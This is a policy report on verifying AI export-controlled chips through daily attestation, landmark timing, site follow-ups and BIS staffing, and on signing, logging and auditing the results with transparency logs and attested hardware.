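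Unverified results are common. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94, or 14%, unverified. BIS chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the 14% rate does not predict how many AI chips would fail to respond. An unverified rating would suit chips that have not responded for a long time, because it puts pressure on the company without accusing it of a violation.

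An authority could use a timetable like this one, in which the periods are illustrative:

| Time since the missed check | What the authority does | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Retries several times and looks for other silent chips at the site | Nothing |
| Day 2 | Sends a notice | Reconnect the chip or explain its absence within three days |
| Day 5 | Requests a live video of the chip | Show the chip and its server |
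| Day 10 | Orders the chip's return or sends an inspector | Ship the chip within 48 hours or admit the inspector |
| Day 30 | Records the chip as unaccounted for and opens an investigation | Answer investigators' questions |

The timetable should be shorter when many chips go silent together. One silent GPU among 8,000 probably has a fault. If 320 GPUs at one site went silent over a weekend and the operator reported no outage, the authority should call on Monday morning and start arranging a visit.

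Operators also need a way to declare that chips are in storage, in transit or retired. A dishonest operator could hide diverted chips under those labels, so the authority might limit storage to 2% of an operator's chips for 30 days unless it approved more. It could also ask to see a random sample of stored chips. For a chip in transit, the operator could supply the carrier's tracking number, and the receiving site would have a deadline to bring the chip online.

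### Landmark timing

A chip that answers correctly might still be in the wrong country. Landmark servers can check its location by timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within about 150 km. Light moves about a third slower in ordinary optical fiber, so the realistic limit is about 100 km.

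Suppose an operator says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server across the border in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 3 ms. That chip must be within 450 km of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because even a signal at light speed would need 25 ms for the round trip. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a chip in Johor with a poor connection could also take 25 ms.

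A separate implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to run such a system. The landmark owner rents servers in existing data centers to act as landmarks, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries. The landmarks first exchange messages over known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on local networks. Chip owners open their firewalls to the landmarks. Each landmark then measures a chip's response time about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, because congestion can only add delay. The system combines the distances from several landmarks and flags a chip only if suspicious readings continue for hours or days.

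Calibrating against ordinary traffic gives tighter location estimates, but an operator could exploit it. If traffic in a region usually travels at half the speed of light in fiber, the system will expect a distant chip to reply slowly. An operator with a private fiber line could make the chip reply faster and so appear closer. The limit based on the speed of light does not have this weakness, but it leaves a larger area where the chip could be. An authority could use the calibrated estimate to choose which chips to investigate, and rely on the physical limit when it needs proof.

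Variation in reply times is a more general problem. If honest replies are sometimes slow, the authority has to allow extra time, which an attacker can use to relay messages from farther away. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allows for about 100 km of fiber. In their simulation of ordinary 5G, honest replies varied by 39 ms, enough for a relay of about 3,900 km. A faster type of 5G link reduced the variation to 2.6 ms, but that design needs a radio inside the GPU package, so it can't help with chips already sold.

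Rajaraman and colleagues set a time limit that one honest reply in 1,000 would exceed. An authority that timed a million chips once a day and investigated every slow reply would get 1,000 false alarms a day. They instead flag a chip only after nine slow replies in 1,000 attempts, which reduces false alarms to about one in a million for each set of 1,000, provided the slow replies are independent. A landmark could time a chip 1,000 times in a few days. The same rule would not work for missed daily checks, because 1,000 daily checks would take almost three years.

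Developers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and NVIDIA is developing its own for Blackwell. Neither has shown that the method withstands a determined operator. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that experts say early prototypes are accurate to a few hundred miles, which could cause false alarms near borders. They think the method is most useful for helping officials decide which chips to check first, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country.

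Cost estimates have risen. In 2024 IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald estimated that firmware development alone would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An authority should budget from the later figures, which still exclude the cost of staff to investigate suspicious readings.

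Avellar and Grunewald would leave the landmarks to chipmakers, but an authority could rent the landmark servers itself, since they need no special hardware. It would still need the chipmaker's firmware, because the timing only works if the chip can sign its reply quickly and predictably.

### Following up in person

Avellar and Grunewald consider several methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. They call a method "novel" if export officials do not yet use it but could build it from existing tools.

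| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Exporter, auditor or BIS |
| Visiting the site | Established | High | BIS or auditor |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | BIS or auditor |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | BIS or auditor |
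| Ordering the return of random chips | Novel | High | BIS or auditor chooses, user ships |
| Landmark timing | Novel | High | Chipmaker, with exporter or user |

These ratings are two researchers' judgments, not test results. The auditors would be private firms accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet.

A live video tour is the quickest way to follow up when a chip stops responding. The auditor tells staff where to walk, which rack to open and what code to hold up to the camera. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, unpredictable instructions matter more than picture quality. Combining the tour with attestation would make it harder to fake. For example, the auditor could ask staff to disconnect a particular server, then confirm that the expected eight chips stop responding.

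A user who receives a return request has 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from another country. BIS could lend a replacement while it examines the original. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Each office should also have a server that can power up a returned chip and check its signature, since a replica could carry the correct serial number.

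A visit gives the strongest evidence, but inspectors have to check people as well as machines. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting the names and credentials of company representatives in advance and testing that equipment works.

### How many analysts a million chips would need

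Checking one million chips once a day means about 12 appraisals a second. Each appraisal involves perhaps ten signature checks, a load that one modern server can handle. If each evidence file is 50 kilobytes, a year of files would need about 18 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

The staffing estimate below depends on assumptions about how many checks end in "inquire" and how long each inquiry takes. It allows half an hour per inquiry. The last column assumes each analyst spends 1,760 hours a year on inquiries, after allowing for weekends, holidays and training.

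| Share of checks needing inquiry | Cases a day | Staff hours a day | Analysts on duty | Analysts employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 6 | 10 |

An average of half an hour per case may be too low. An analyst can close a case quickly when the operator left debugging on after a test, but an H100 with repaired memory may require maintenance records, a driver update and a second check. If one case in ten took five hours and the rest took half an hour, the average would be nearly an hour and the authority would need almost twice as many analysts.

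Automation could reduce the number of cases. If a network fault caused one check in 1,000 to fail and the faults were independent, a single retry would leave about one case a day instead of 1,000. The system should also combine related failures. A faulty driver might affect all eight GPUs in a server, so 1,000 failed checks could come from only 125 problems. A chip that fails every day for a week should remain one case.

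Chipmakers do not appear to have published how often legitimate GPUs fail attestation across a large fleet. Neither the 0.45% annual replacement rate for broken hardware nor BIS's 14% rate of unverified visits can substitute for the assumed inquiry rate. Most broken chips would stop responding instead of failing a check, and BIS's figure comes from suspicious shipments.

A pilot could measure the inquiry rate. Checking 10,000 chips daily for 30 days would give an authority 300,000 results. A true inquiry rate of 0.1% would produce about 300 cases, and a rate of 0.01% about 30. A month would therefore be enough to tell whether the authority needed around 100 analysts or around ten. The pilot should include several operators and at least one driver release, because failures are likely to come in groups.

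### When reference values arrive late

Suppose NVIDIA releases a new driver on a Tuesday but publishes the driver's reference manifest a week later. By the next day, operators have installed the driver on 5% of a million chips. The verifier finds no manifest for those 50,000 chips and sends them all to inquiry.

At half an hour each, these cases would take 25,000 hours, or 50 days for the 63 analysts on duty if they did nothing else. But they already have 500 hours of ordinary cases a day, so the backlog would never shrink. Ten new analysts assigned only to the backlog would clear it in about 17 months, but NVIDIA would release several more drivers in that time.

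The authority should treat the missing manifest as one case. One analyst would ask NVIDIA about it while the system held the 50,000 results as pending. The verifier could still check each chip's identity, revocation status, signature, nonce and VBIOS, and immediately send any other problem to an analyst. When the manifest arrived, the verifier could reappraise all 50,000 saved files in about 70 minutes at its normal rate.

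A dishonest operator might use the delay to hide altered firmware among the pending results. The authority can limit this by setting a deadline, such as seven days, and rechecking every affected chip with a new nonce once it has the manifest. It should also save the original evidence, so that an operator who restores approved firmware before the second check still has to explain the first result.

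### What BIS has now

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. In July 2026, BIS head Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler said the unit already had more cases and leads than it could handle. Employing 104 analysts for AI chips would take more than a third of its positions.

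BIS has requested a large expansion for fiscal 2027:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Most of the new posts would go to criminal investigators. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports a request for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, costing nearly $152 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) lists another 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases. Those 57 would be fewer than the 63 analysts needed on duty at the higher inquiry rate, and BIS wants them to cover every kind of export, not just chips.

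The request also includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 per post. Kessler said they would make technical assessments and licensing decisions, so work on a verifier would take time from those tasks. As a rough guide, 104 analysts at $308,000 each would cost $32 million a year. Adding 12 engineers to maintain the verifier, plus the landmark network from the September estimate, would bring the total to between $38 million and $48 million. At the lower inquiry rate, the total would be $9 million to $19 million. Even $48 million is less than $50 a year per chip, and these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a license fee could cover it.

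Hiring takes time even when money is available. A former senior BIS agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that new agents could need months or longer to learn the export rules well enough to investigate. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without assessing its long-term staffing needs.

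An agency can also lose funding during the year. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. An agency can postpone some inspections after such a cut, but a gap in daily attestation would give smugglers time to move chips unnoticed. Multi-year funding would suit a verifier better.

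#### Inspections and unfinished cases

BIS physically checks only a small share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 through 2024, out of more than nine million exports. At the higher inquiry rate, a chip verifier would produce more than 642 cases in a single day.

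The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had failed to add the Chinese companies to the watch list. Managers did not know about these delays until the audit, partly because the case system could not send alerts and supervisors had to open each record individually. BIS agreed with the auditors' recommendations and plans to replace its computer systems.

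A verifier connected to that case system could make the problem worse by adding thousands of alerts that nobody reads. Before starting daily checks, the authority should therefore build a case system with automatic deadlines, a named analyst for each case and a daily list of overdue work. In *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, the Washington think tank CSIS similarly expects better data analysis to reveal more companies that are probably shells. BIS would need more people to investigate them.

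Site visits could also exceed BIS's capacity. If one inquiry in 100 led to a visit, the higher rate would mean 3,650 visits a year. Each of the 25 overseas officials would have to make 146 on top of their other work, or 56 if there were 65 officials. The real number should be lower because several suspect chips will often be at the same site, but BIS would probably still need video tours and outside auditors for routine cases.

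BIS is also taking on new duties under a rule it issued on November 16, 2026, which adds controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centers that offer remote access to computing power (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A realistic first program might cover 50,000 Blackwell chips in a few high-risk countries. At the 0.1% rate, that would produce 50 cases a day, which would take 25 hours of work and occupy about five full-time analysts.

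### Public bodies that do comparable work

The US National Security Agency already publishes open-source verifier software that is close to the regulator-run design. The software, HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up), checks computers that contain a Trusted Platform Module. It examines the manufacturer's certificates for the security module and the computer, and can compare firmware measurements with the manufacturer's reference manifests. If the computer passes, HIRS issues its own certificate for later use.

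HIRS doesn't read NVIDIA's GPU reports, so an authority would have to add that feature. Its users generally check computers they own and can take a suspicious machine off the network themselves, while an export authority has to persuade a foreign company to cooperate. The NSA's experience is therefore more relevant to writing and maintaining the software than to handling disputed results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with computer makers to test a wider system that included HIRS, and published its guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), in 2022. Manufacturers supplied a signed list of the parts in each laptop or server, and the buyer's software checked each delivered machine against its list. The buyer could repeat the check while the computer was in use and record the results in an inventory system. An authority could run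 the same kind of check when AI servers reach a data center and create their registry entries then. NIST built the system in a laboratory, so the guide doesn't show how many analysts a million devices would require.

The closest treaty example is the International Data Centre in Vienna, part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). It receives data from more than 300 facilities worldwide that detect earthquakes, underwater sounds, low-frequency sound waves and radioactive particles. Host countries operate the stations, but the stations sign their data and the center checks the signatures. Its software produces a first list of events within hours, which analysts then review.

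The center sends its data and findings to member states, and each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A chip verifier could divide the work the same way, with a technical body issuing attestation results and governments deciding how to respond. The center also shows that rival countries can jointly fund one technical service and all receive its data.

A few hundred monitoring stations in fixed locations are enough to cover the world, whereas AI chips number in the millions, change owners and break down. If one seismic station stops reporting, its neighbors may still detect an explosion, but checking other chips can't verify a missing one.

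### In-house, contracted and shared services

An in-house team gives the authority the most direct control, since its engineers can change the policy the same day and keep investigations secret. Recruitment is the main difficulty because the people who best understand NVIDIA's reports may already work for NVIDIA or its customers at much higher salaries. A small team could also come to depend on NVIDIA's engineers to explain every unusual mismatch. If analysts closed cases whenever NVIDIA called a mismatch harmless, NVIDIA would in effect be deciding the results again. The authority should ask for a technical explanation it can test, and record how often it accepts one without testing it.

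A contractor could hire faster than the authority and add staff when a driver release causes problems. But it might save money by sending the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service and passing on the result. It might also sell NVIDIA equipment or work for the operators it checks. The contract should ban the use of remote verdicts and require the contractor to disclose its business with chipmakers and operators. The authority should own the code and case records so that it can change contractors. It could also plant altered evidence files among the real ones to test whether the contractor catches them.

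The same concern about money applies to private auditors. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, a strict auditor could lose customers. To avoid this, BIS could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fee.

A shared service would let several export authorities or treaty members split the cost. Ten countries with 100,000 chips each could share one verifier and one team of engineers instead of each having their own. Smaller countries would gain most, since they might otherwise accept the chipmaker's verdict. But members would have to agree on who could see evidence from one another's data centers. The chipmaker could also regain influence by funding the service, lending it engineers or supplying the only software it used. Members should therefore pay for the service through fixed contributions, and at least one should run a separate verifier on a sample of the evidence.

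For a first program, BIS could combine an in-house team with contractors. About a dozen government engineers would maintain the verifier, write the policy and make final decisions, and contractors would contact operators about routine failures. Contractors could close a case when a new check passed and the explanation was on an approved list. Government staff would decide all other cases, including any where the only evidence of an innocent cause came from the chipmaker.

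## Signing, logging and auditing the results

An operator that loses its license over a failed check may appeal two years later, after the chip's firmware has changed and the analyst has moved to another job. To defend the decision, the authority needs a record complete enough for someone else to repeat the appraisal. It also has to show that its staff have not edited or deleted results, because an authority that runs its own verifier can hide a failure as easily as a chipmaker can.

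### The result record

The table shows a record for the H100 that failed its second check because one measurement did not match. The added values are also invented.

| Field | Sample value | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | `5129…7730` | Links the result to the chip registry |
| Times (UTC), March 9, 2027 | Nonce sent 14:02:07, evidence received 14:02:31, result signed 14:02:32 | Limits how old the chip's signature can be |
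| Nonce | `e25b…3f18` | Ties the evidence to this request |
| Evidence | Hash `a3f0…61bd` | Identifies the archived file |
| Driver manifest | 550.90.07, hash `0c77…e4a2` | Fixes the reference values for the driver |
| VBIOS manifest | 96.00.9F.00.04, hash `d81e…5b30` | Fixes the reference values for the firmware |
| Revocation data | 9 hours old, hash `7b42…c90f` | Shows what the authority knew at the time |
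| Appraisal policy | Version 3.2, hash `f5a6…1e88` | Fixes the rules |
| Verifier build | Version 1.8.4, hash `29cd…b073` | Identifies the exact program |
| Outcome | Inquire | |
| Reason | Index 14: expected `4be1…02cd`, found `90d7…b16a` | Gives the operator something to answer |
| Signing key | 2027-Q1 | Tells a reader which public key to use |

The record needs hashes as well as version numbers, because an official could change a rule in policy 3.2 without changing the version number. When an analyst closes the case, the authority should add a new record that refers to this one. An auditor can then see both the original mismatch and the explanation that the analyst accepted.

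When a result is shared outside the authority, the chip's identity can be replaced with a pseudonym, such as a keyed hash of the identity. Nobody can compute a keyed hash without the secret key, whereas anyone with a list of chip identities could compute a plain hash of each one and look for a match. If the authority uses a different key for each recipient, two recipients cannot match chips by comparing their pseudonyms.

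### EAR and AR4SI

The IETF is drafting two documents that would give attestation results a common format. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz et al., 2026) defines a vocabulary for a verifier's conclusions, and *EAT Attestation Results* (EAR; Fossati, Voit et al., 2026) defines the signed message that carries them.

AR4SI covers eight aspects of a device, including its identity, its hardware and the programs in its memory. The verifier gives each aspect a numerical code in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (the device is untrustworthy in this respect) or none. Under "hardware", for example, code 2 means the hardware and firmware are genuine, and code 32 means they are genuine but have known security flaws. Code 99 means a cryptographic check of the evidence failed. Code −1, which means the verifier malfunctioned, is in the "none" tier,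 so a licensing officer should never treat "none" as a pass.

Two states could both follow the format and still describe the same chip differently. For the H100 with one mismatch, a verifier could report code 33 under "executables", which warns of unrecognized material in memory, or code 97 under "hardware", which contraindicates a device whose firmware the verifier should recognize but does not. To prevent such disagreements, a treaty body would need to publish a table that assigns each kind of finding to a code.

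An EAR message must include the time of issue, the verifier's developer and build, and a status for each device the verifier appraised. The overall status can't be better than the worst individual finding. The chip's nonce, the policy identifiers and the original evidence are optional, and no standard field holds the hashes of the manifests. An authority could make the optional fields compulsory in its own rules and put the manifest hashes in the section that EAR reserves for facts the verifier adds. Location findings from landmark timing may eventually get a standard form, since IETF's *geoAR* (2026) is a draft for expressing them in attestation results.

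Voit and colleagues leave it to the verifier's operator to publish what the verifier evaluates, and they treat proof of how the verifier reached a conclusion as out of scope. An auditor needs that proof, so even a complete EAR message does not replace the archive of evidence, manifests and policies.

Both documents were still drafts in May 2026, and those versions were due to expire in November unless the working group replaced them. The EAR draft was waiting for a document it cites, and its security considerations section contained only the word "TODO". Fossati and colleagues rate the Go library as alpha and the C and Rust libraries as pre-alpha. An authority could still adopt the format now, because each message includes the draft version it follows. It should archive that draft with its records, since a later version may change the meaning of a field.

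### Custody of the signing key

Anyone who holds the authority's signing key can issue a false pass that every relying party will accept. The authority should therefore generate the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. Such a device can easily sign a million results a day.

The module prevents someone from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the verifier can still send it false results to sign. Separating duties makes this harder. One team could write the policy, another run the verifier and a third manage the module, with no one on more than one team. The authority can also compare the module's count of signatures with the number of published results each day. If the module has signed 1,000,004 results and the authority has published 1,000,000, the authority has to account for the four extra signatures.

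A second key, kept offline, should certify the everyday signing key. The authority could then replace the everyday key every three months without asking each relying party to install a new root. It could require three of five senior officers to be present before anyone uses the offline key. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* requires issuers of signed statements to rotate their keys and to avoid using one key for several purposes. The key that signs attestation results should therefore not also sign software updates or inspection orders.

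If someone steals the everyday key, past results become doubtful too, because the thief can sign a new result with an old date. A reader who has only the signature can't tell the forgery from a genuine result from that date. An independent record of which results existed before the theft solves most of the problem.

Suppose the authority discovers on June 20 that its signing key was stolen, possibly as early as June 3. It revokes the key and tells relying parties to accept results signed with it only if the independent record shows that they existed before June 3. It then reappraises the archived evidence from the 17 days in doubt and signs the results with a new key. Ten servers running at the normal rate can complete these 17 million appraisals in less than two days.

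### How a transparency log works

A transparency log can serve as the independent record. It also limits what the authority can do, since a signature alone does not stop the authority, which owns the key, from deleting or replacing an embarrassing result. Most of the methods come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

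Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the log as a tree of hashes. With eight results, the tree looks like this:

```
                   ROOT
               /          \
          ABCD              EFGH
         /    \            /    \
       AB      CD        EF      GH
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

A is the hash of the first result, B of the second, and so on. AB is the hash of A and B joined together, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and the root covers everything below it. In symbols:

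leaf = H(0x00 ∥ result)

node = H(0x01 ∥ left ∥ right)

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a node in the middle of the tree as a result. If an official changes one character in the third result, C changes, and so do CD, ABCD and the root. The log publishes a signed summary, called a checkpoint, that contains the root and the number of entries.

To prove that the third result is in the log, the log's operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes D, AB and EFGH. A licensing officer's software hashes the result to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines CD with AB to get ABCD, and then combines ABCD with EFGH. If the final hash equals the published root, the result is in the log.

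A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When the log held four results, its root was ABCD. Anyone who saved that root needs only EFGH to confirm that the new root covers the same four results in the same order.

The proofs stay small because each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. One million results a day make 365 million entries in a year. That is between 2²⁸ (about 268 million) and 2²⁹ (about 537 million), so an inclusion proof needs at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash, by the bound Laurie and colleagues give, which brings it to 960 bytes.

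Existing certificate logs handle more entries than a log of chip results would. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate issuer, reports in *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) that it was issuing over four million certificates a day in March 2024, each of which had to go into two logs. One of its logs held over 700 million entries. Feisty Duck reports that one log with a newer, cheaper design costs about $10,000 a year to run. A log for chip results would therefore add almost nothing to a budget that has to cover dozens of analysts.

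In the original Certificate Transparency design, a log returned a signed promise to add an entry within a set time. Let's Encrypt (2025) explains that the newer design eliminates this delay. Valsorda, who proposed it, notes that users of the latest transparency logs check actual inclusion proofs. An authority should likewise obtain and check the inclusion proof for each result before releasing it.

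#### Witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing Washington one with a failed check and Kuala Lumpur one without it. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats their auditing methods, so they treat each log as a trusted party.

Witnesses can prevent a log from showing conflicting trees to different readers. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a witness as an independent party that signs a checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with every earlier one it has signed. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers require signatures from three. Two conflicting trees would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

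Witnesses see only hashes, so a treaty could let rival states act as witnesses without showing them any operator's data. Transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but they all come from one team, TrustFabric. Member states should build or commission their own, because 15 devices with the same hidden flaw would give little more protection than one.

#### SCITT

The IETF has extended these methods to signed statements of any kind. Its architecture, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. A companion document on how programs submit statements was in final editing, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. SCITT is therefore a firmer basis for an authority's system than either draft on attestation results.

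In a draft of the standard, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) compare the process to notarization. The issuer, here the authority's verifier, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, adds the statement to the log, and returns a receipt containing the inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. Microsoft already runs a service that issues such receipts.

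The standard requires the service to record its admission rules in the log before applying them. An authority could do the same with its appraisal policy. If the authority logged policy 3.3 on April 1, no official could write a stricter rule in May and claim that it had applied to a check in April.

An issuer can register the same statement with several services. The authority should use at least one that it does not run, perhaps at a national archive or a university. If someone steals a log's signing key, the IETF allows the service to roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. A rollback could also remove genuine results, so the authority should keep its own copies and register them again afterward.

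#### What a log leaves unproved

A log lets outsiders detect whether anyone has removed or altered a result, but it is not evidence that the result was correct. If a faulty verifier passes a chip with altered firmware, the log will preserve the false pass. The IETF notes that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it.

An issuer can also choose which statements to register. An authority that wanted to protect a favored exporter could run a check, see it fail and never log the result. To prevent this, the authority could log the day's planned checks before sending any nonces. Each planned check would then need a logged result within, say, 24 hours, even if the result was only "no reply". An auditor could count the missing results without reading any evidence.

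### The audit

An audit team should report to someone other than the head of the verifier program. For BIS, that could be the Commerce Department's inspector general. The team could carry out four tests:

1. **Repeat old appraisals.** The team draws a random sample of results and runs the archived evidence through the archived verifier, with the policy, manifests and revocation data that the record identifies. It should get the same outcome each time.
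2. **Submit evidence that should fail.** The team adds bad cases to the daily stream without telling the verifier's operators which ones they are.
3. **Rebuild the verifier.** The team compiles the published source code and compares the resulting program's hash with the one in the results.
4. **Look for chips that nobody has examined.** The team compares the registry with the log and lists every chip that has gone too long without a result.

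Repeat appraisals only work if the verifier gives the same answer every time, so it must take the date as an input instead of reading the computer's clock. Otherwise a valid result would fail when rechecked after a manifest's certificate had expired. A sample of 3,000 with no discrepancies would give 95% confidence that fewer than one result in 1,000 was wrong. Almost 1,000 results a day could still be wrong, so a larger test is worthwhile. Twelve servers could repeat a whole year's appraisals in about a month.

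This test covers only the software's decisions. When an analyst has closed an inquiry because of a repair record, an auditor has to read the record and perhaps call the repair company. The sample should include extra cases of this kind, especially from operators that had many inquiries, all of which analysts closed quickly.

Altered files are useful for testing the signature check, but they can't test the policy. Changing a measurement breaks the chip's signature, so the verifier rejects the file before applying the policy. To test the policy, the auditors need genuine chips that it should reject. They could keep a few GPUs of their own, leave debugging on in one, install outdated firmware on another, and register them under the name of an ordinary-looking company. If either chip passed, the auditors would know the fault lay in the policy or the code that applies it.

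Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different programs, because compilers may insert the date or a folder name. A reproducible build fixes the compiler version, libraries and settings so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. TrustFabric uses reproducible builds for its witness devices. A matching hash shows that the published code produces the program named in the results, but not that the authority's server was running that program, since a dishonest operator could run another one and write the expected hash in each record.

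Auditors searching for unexamined chips can't rely on the registry alone, because an official could hide a chip by deleting its entry. The authority should log a hash of the whole registry each day, so that auditors can ask for the copies from any two days and examine what changed. Auditors should also compare the registry with shipping records from customs or the chipmaker.

### Running the verifier in attested hardware

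An authority could run the verifier in a protected environment, such as an Intel enclave, to show outsiders which build of the verifier produced a result.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The processor measures the AI model, the scoring rules and the software before the evaluation starts. The protected environment then generates a new signing key, and the processor authenticates the key in its signed report. The program uses this key to sign a bundle containing the scores, a timestamp, and hashes of the application and of the input the model received. The bundle goes into a hash-tree log. If an employee changed a score afterward, the signature would no longer be valid.

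In a chip verifier, the appraisal program and policy would replace the model and scoring rules. An administrator could still switch the server off or withhold evidence from it, but could not turn a fail into a pass. Since the environment creates a new key each time it starts, the authority would need to certify each new key with its long-term key, and only after someone had checked the processor's report.

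This arrangement becomes circular if the same company makes the processor and the AI chips. NVIDIA, for example, sells server processors as well as GPUs. If the verifier ran on an NVIDIA processor, NVIDIA's certificate would be the evidence that the program checking NVIDIA's chips was genuine. An intruder with NVIDIA's factory keys could then forge both the chip and the verifier. The authority can avoid this for NVIDIA GPUs by running the verifier on an Intel or AMD processor, but AMD also makes AI accelerators, so the verifier that checks those should not run on an AMD processor.

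An authority could get better protection by running the verifier on both an Intel and an AMD machine and accepting a result only if the two agreed. An intruder would then have to compromise both companies. Apple does something similar in Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling customers' AI requests on servers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for components that could leak user data, Apple bases software attestation on at least two independent vendors' roots of trust. Bicakci also recommends a mix of vendors for high-stakes decisions, and warns that a hostile state with detailed knowledge of a processor might be able to forge that processor's reports.

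For an export office that runs the verifier in its own building, attested hardware mainly protects against dishonest insiders, and separation of duties may achieve much the same at lower cost. Attested hardware is more useful to a treaty body, but China might not trust assurances from two American companies. If a state can see the evidence, repeating the appraisal is more convincing than relying on attested hardware, which is most valuable when the evidence has to stay secret.

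### What operators may see and contest

The operator already has the signed evidence, since the evidence passed through the operator's server. The authority should also send the operator each result, along with the reason for it and the policy, manifests and revocation data used to reach it. The operator could then hire an expert to repeat the appraisal before deciding whether to appeal.

In Bicakci's design, applicants can't see the scoring rules because they might tailor their proposals to the model. Chip rules need less secrecy, because an operator that knows the reference value for index 14 still can't make a genuine chip report it without running approved firmware or breaking the chip's security. The authority does need to keep confidential the timing of checks, informants' tips and anything about other operators. It may also want to withhold some forbidden measurements during an investigation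 to avoid warning a suspect.

An operator might dispute a result on several grounds:

- The verifier made an error, which an expert can test by repeating the appraisal.
- The manifest was wrong or incomplete, in which case the authority has to ask the chipmaker.
- The measurement was accurate but had an innocent cause, such as a memory repair.
- The chip failed to answer because of a power cut or network fault.
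- The registry gave the wrong owner, perhaps after a resale.

A new check with a fresh nonce can settle some of these disputes within an hour, but it does not cancel the earlier result.

BIS's regulations already let companies appeal many of its administrative decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau, normally within 45 days. That official is not well suited to judge a dispute about firmware measurements and has an interest in defending the verifier. A small panel of outside engineers could first give a written opinion on the technical question. The authority should not seize chips or cancel a license over a disputed mismatch until the panel has reported, unless it has other evidence that the operator is moving chips.

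### Results as evidence in court

US courts have rules for electronic records that suit attestation results well. The party offering a record must show that it is authentic before a jury can consider it. Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic system produced the record and gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify copies of electronic data by a process of digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. The opposing side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

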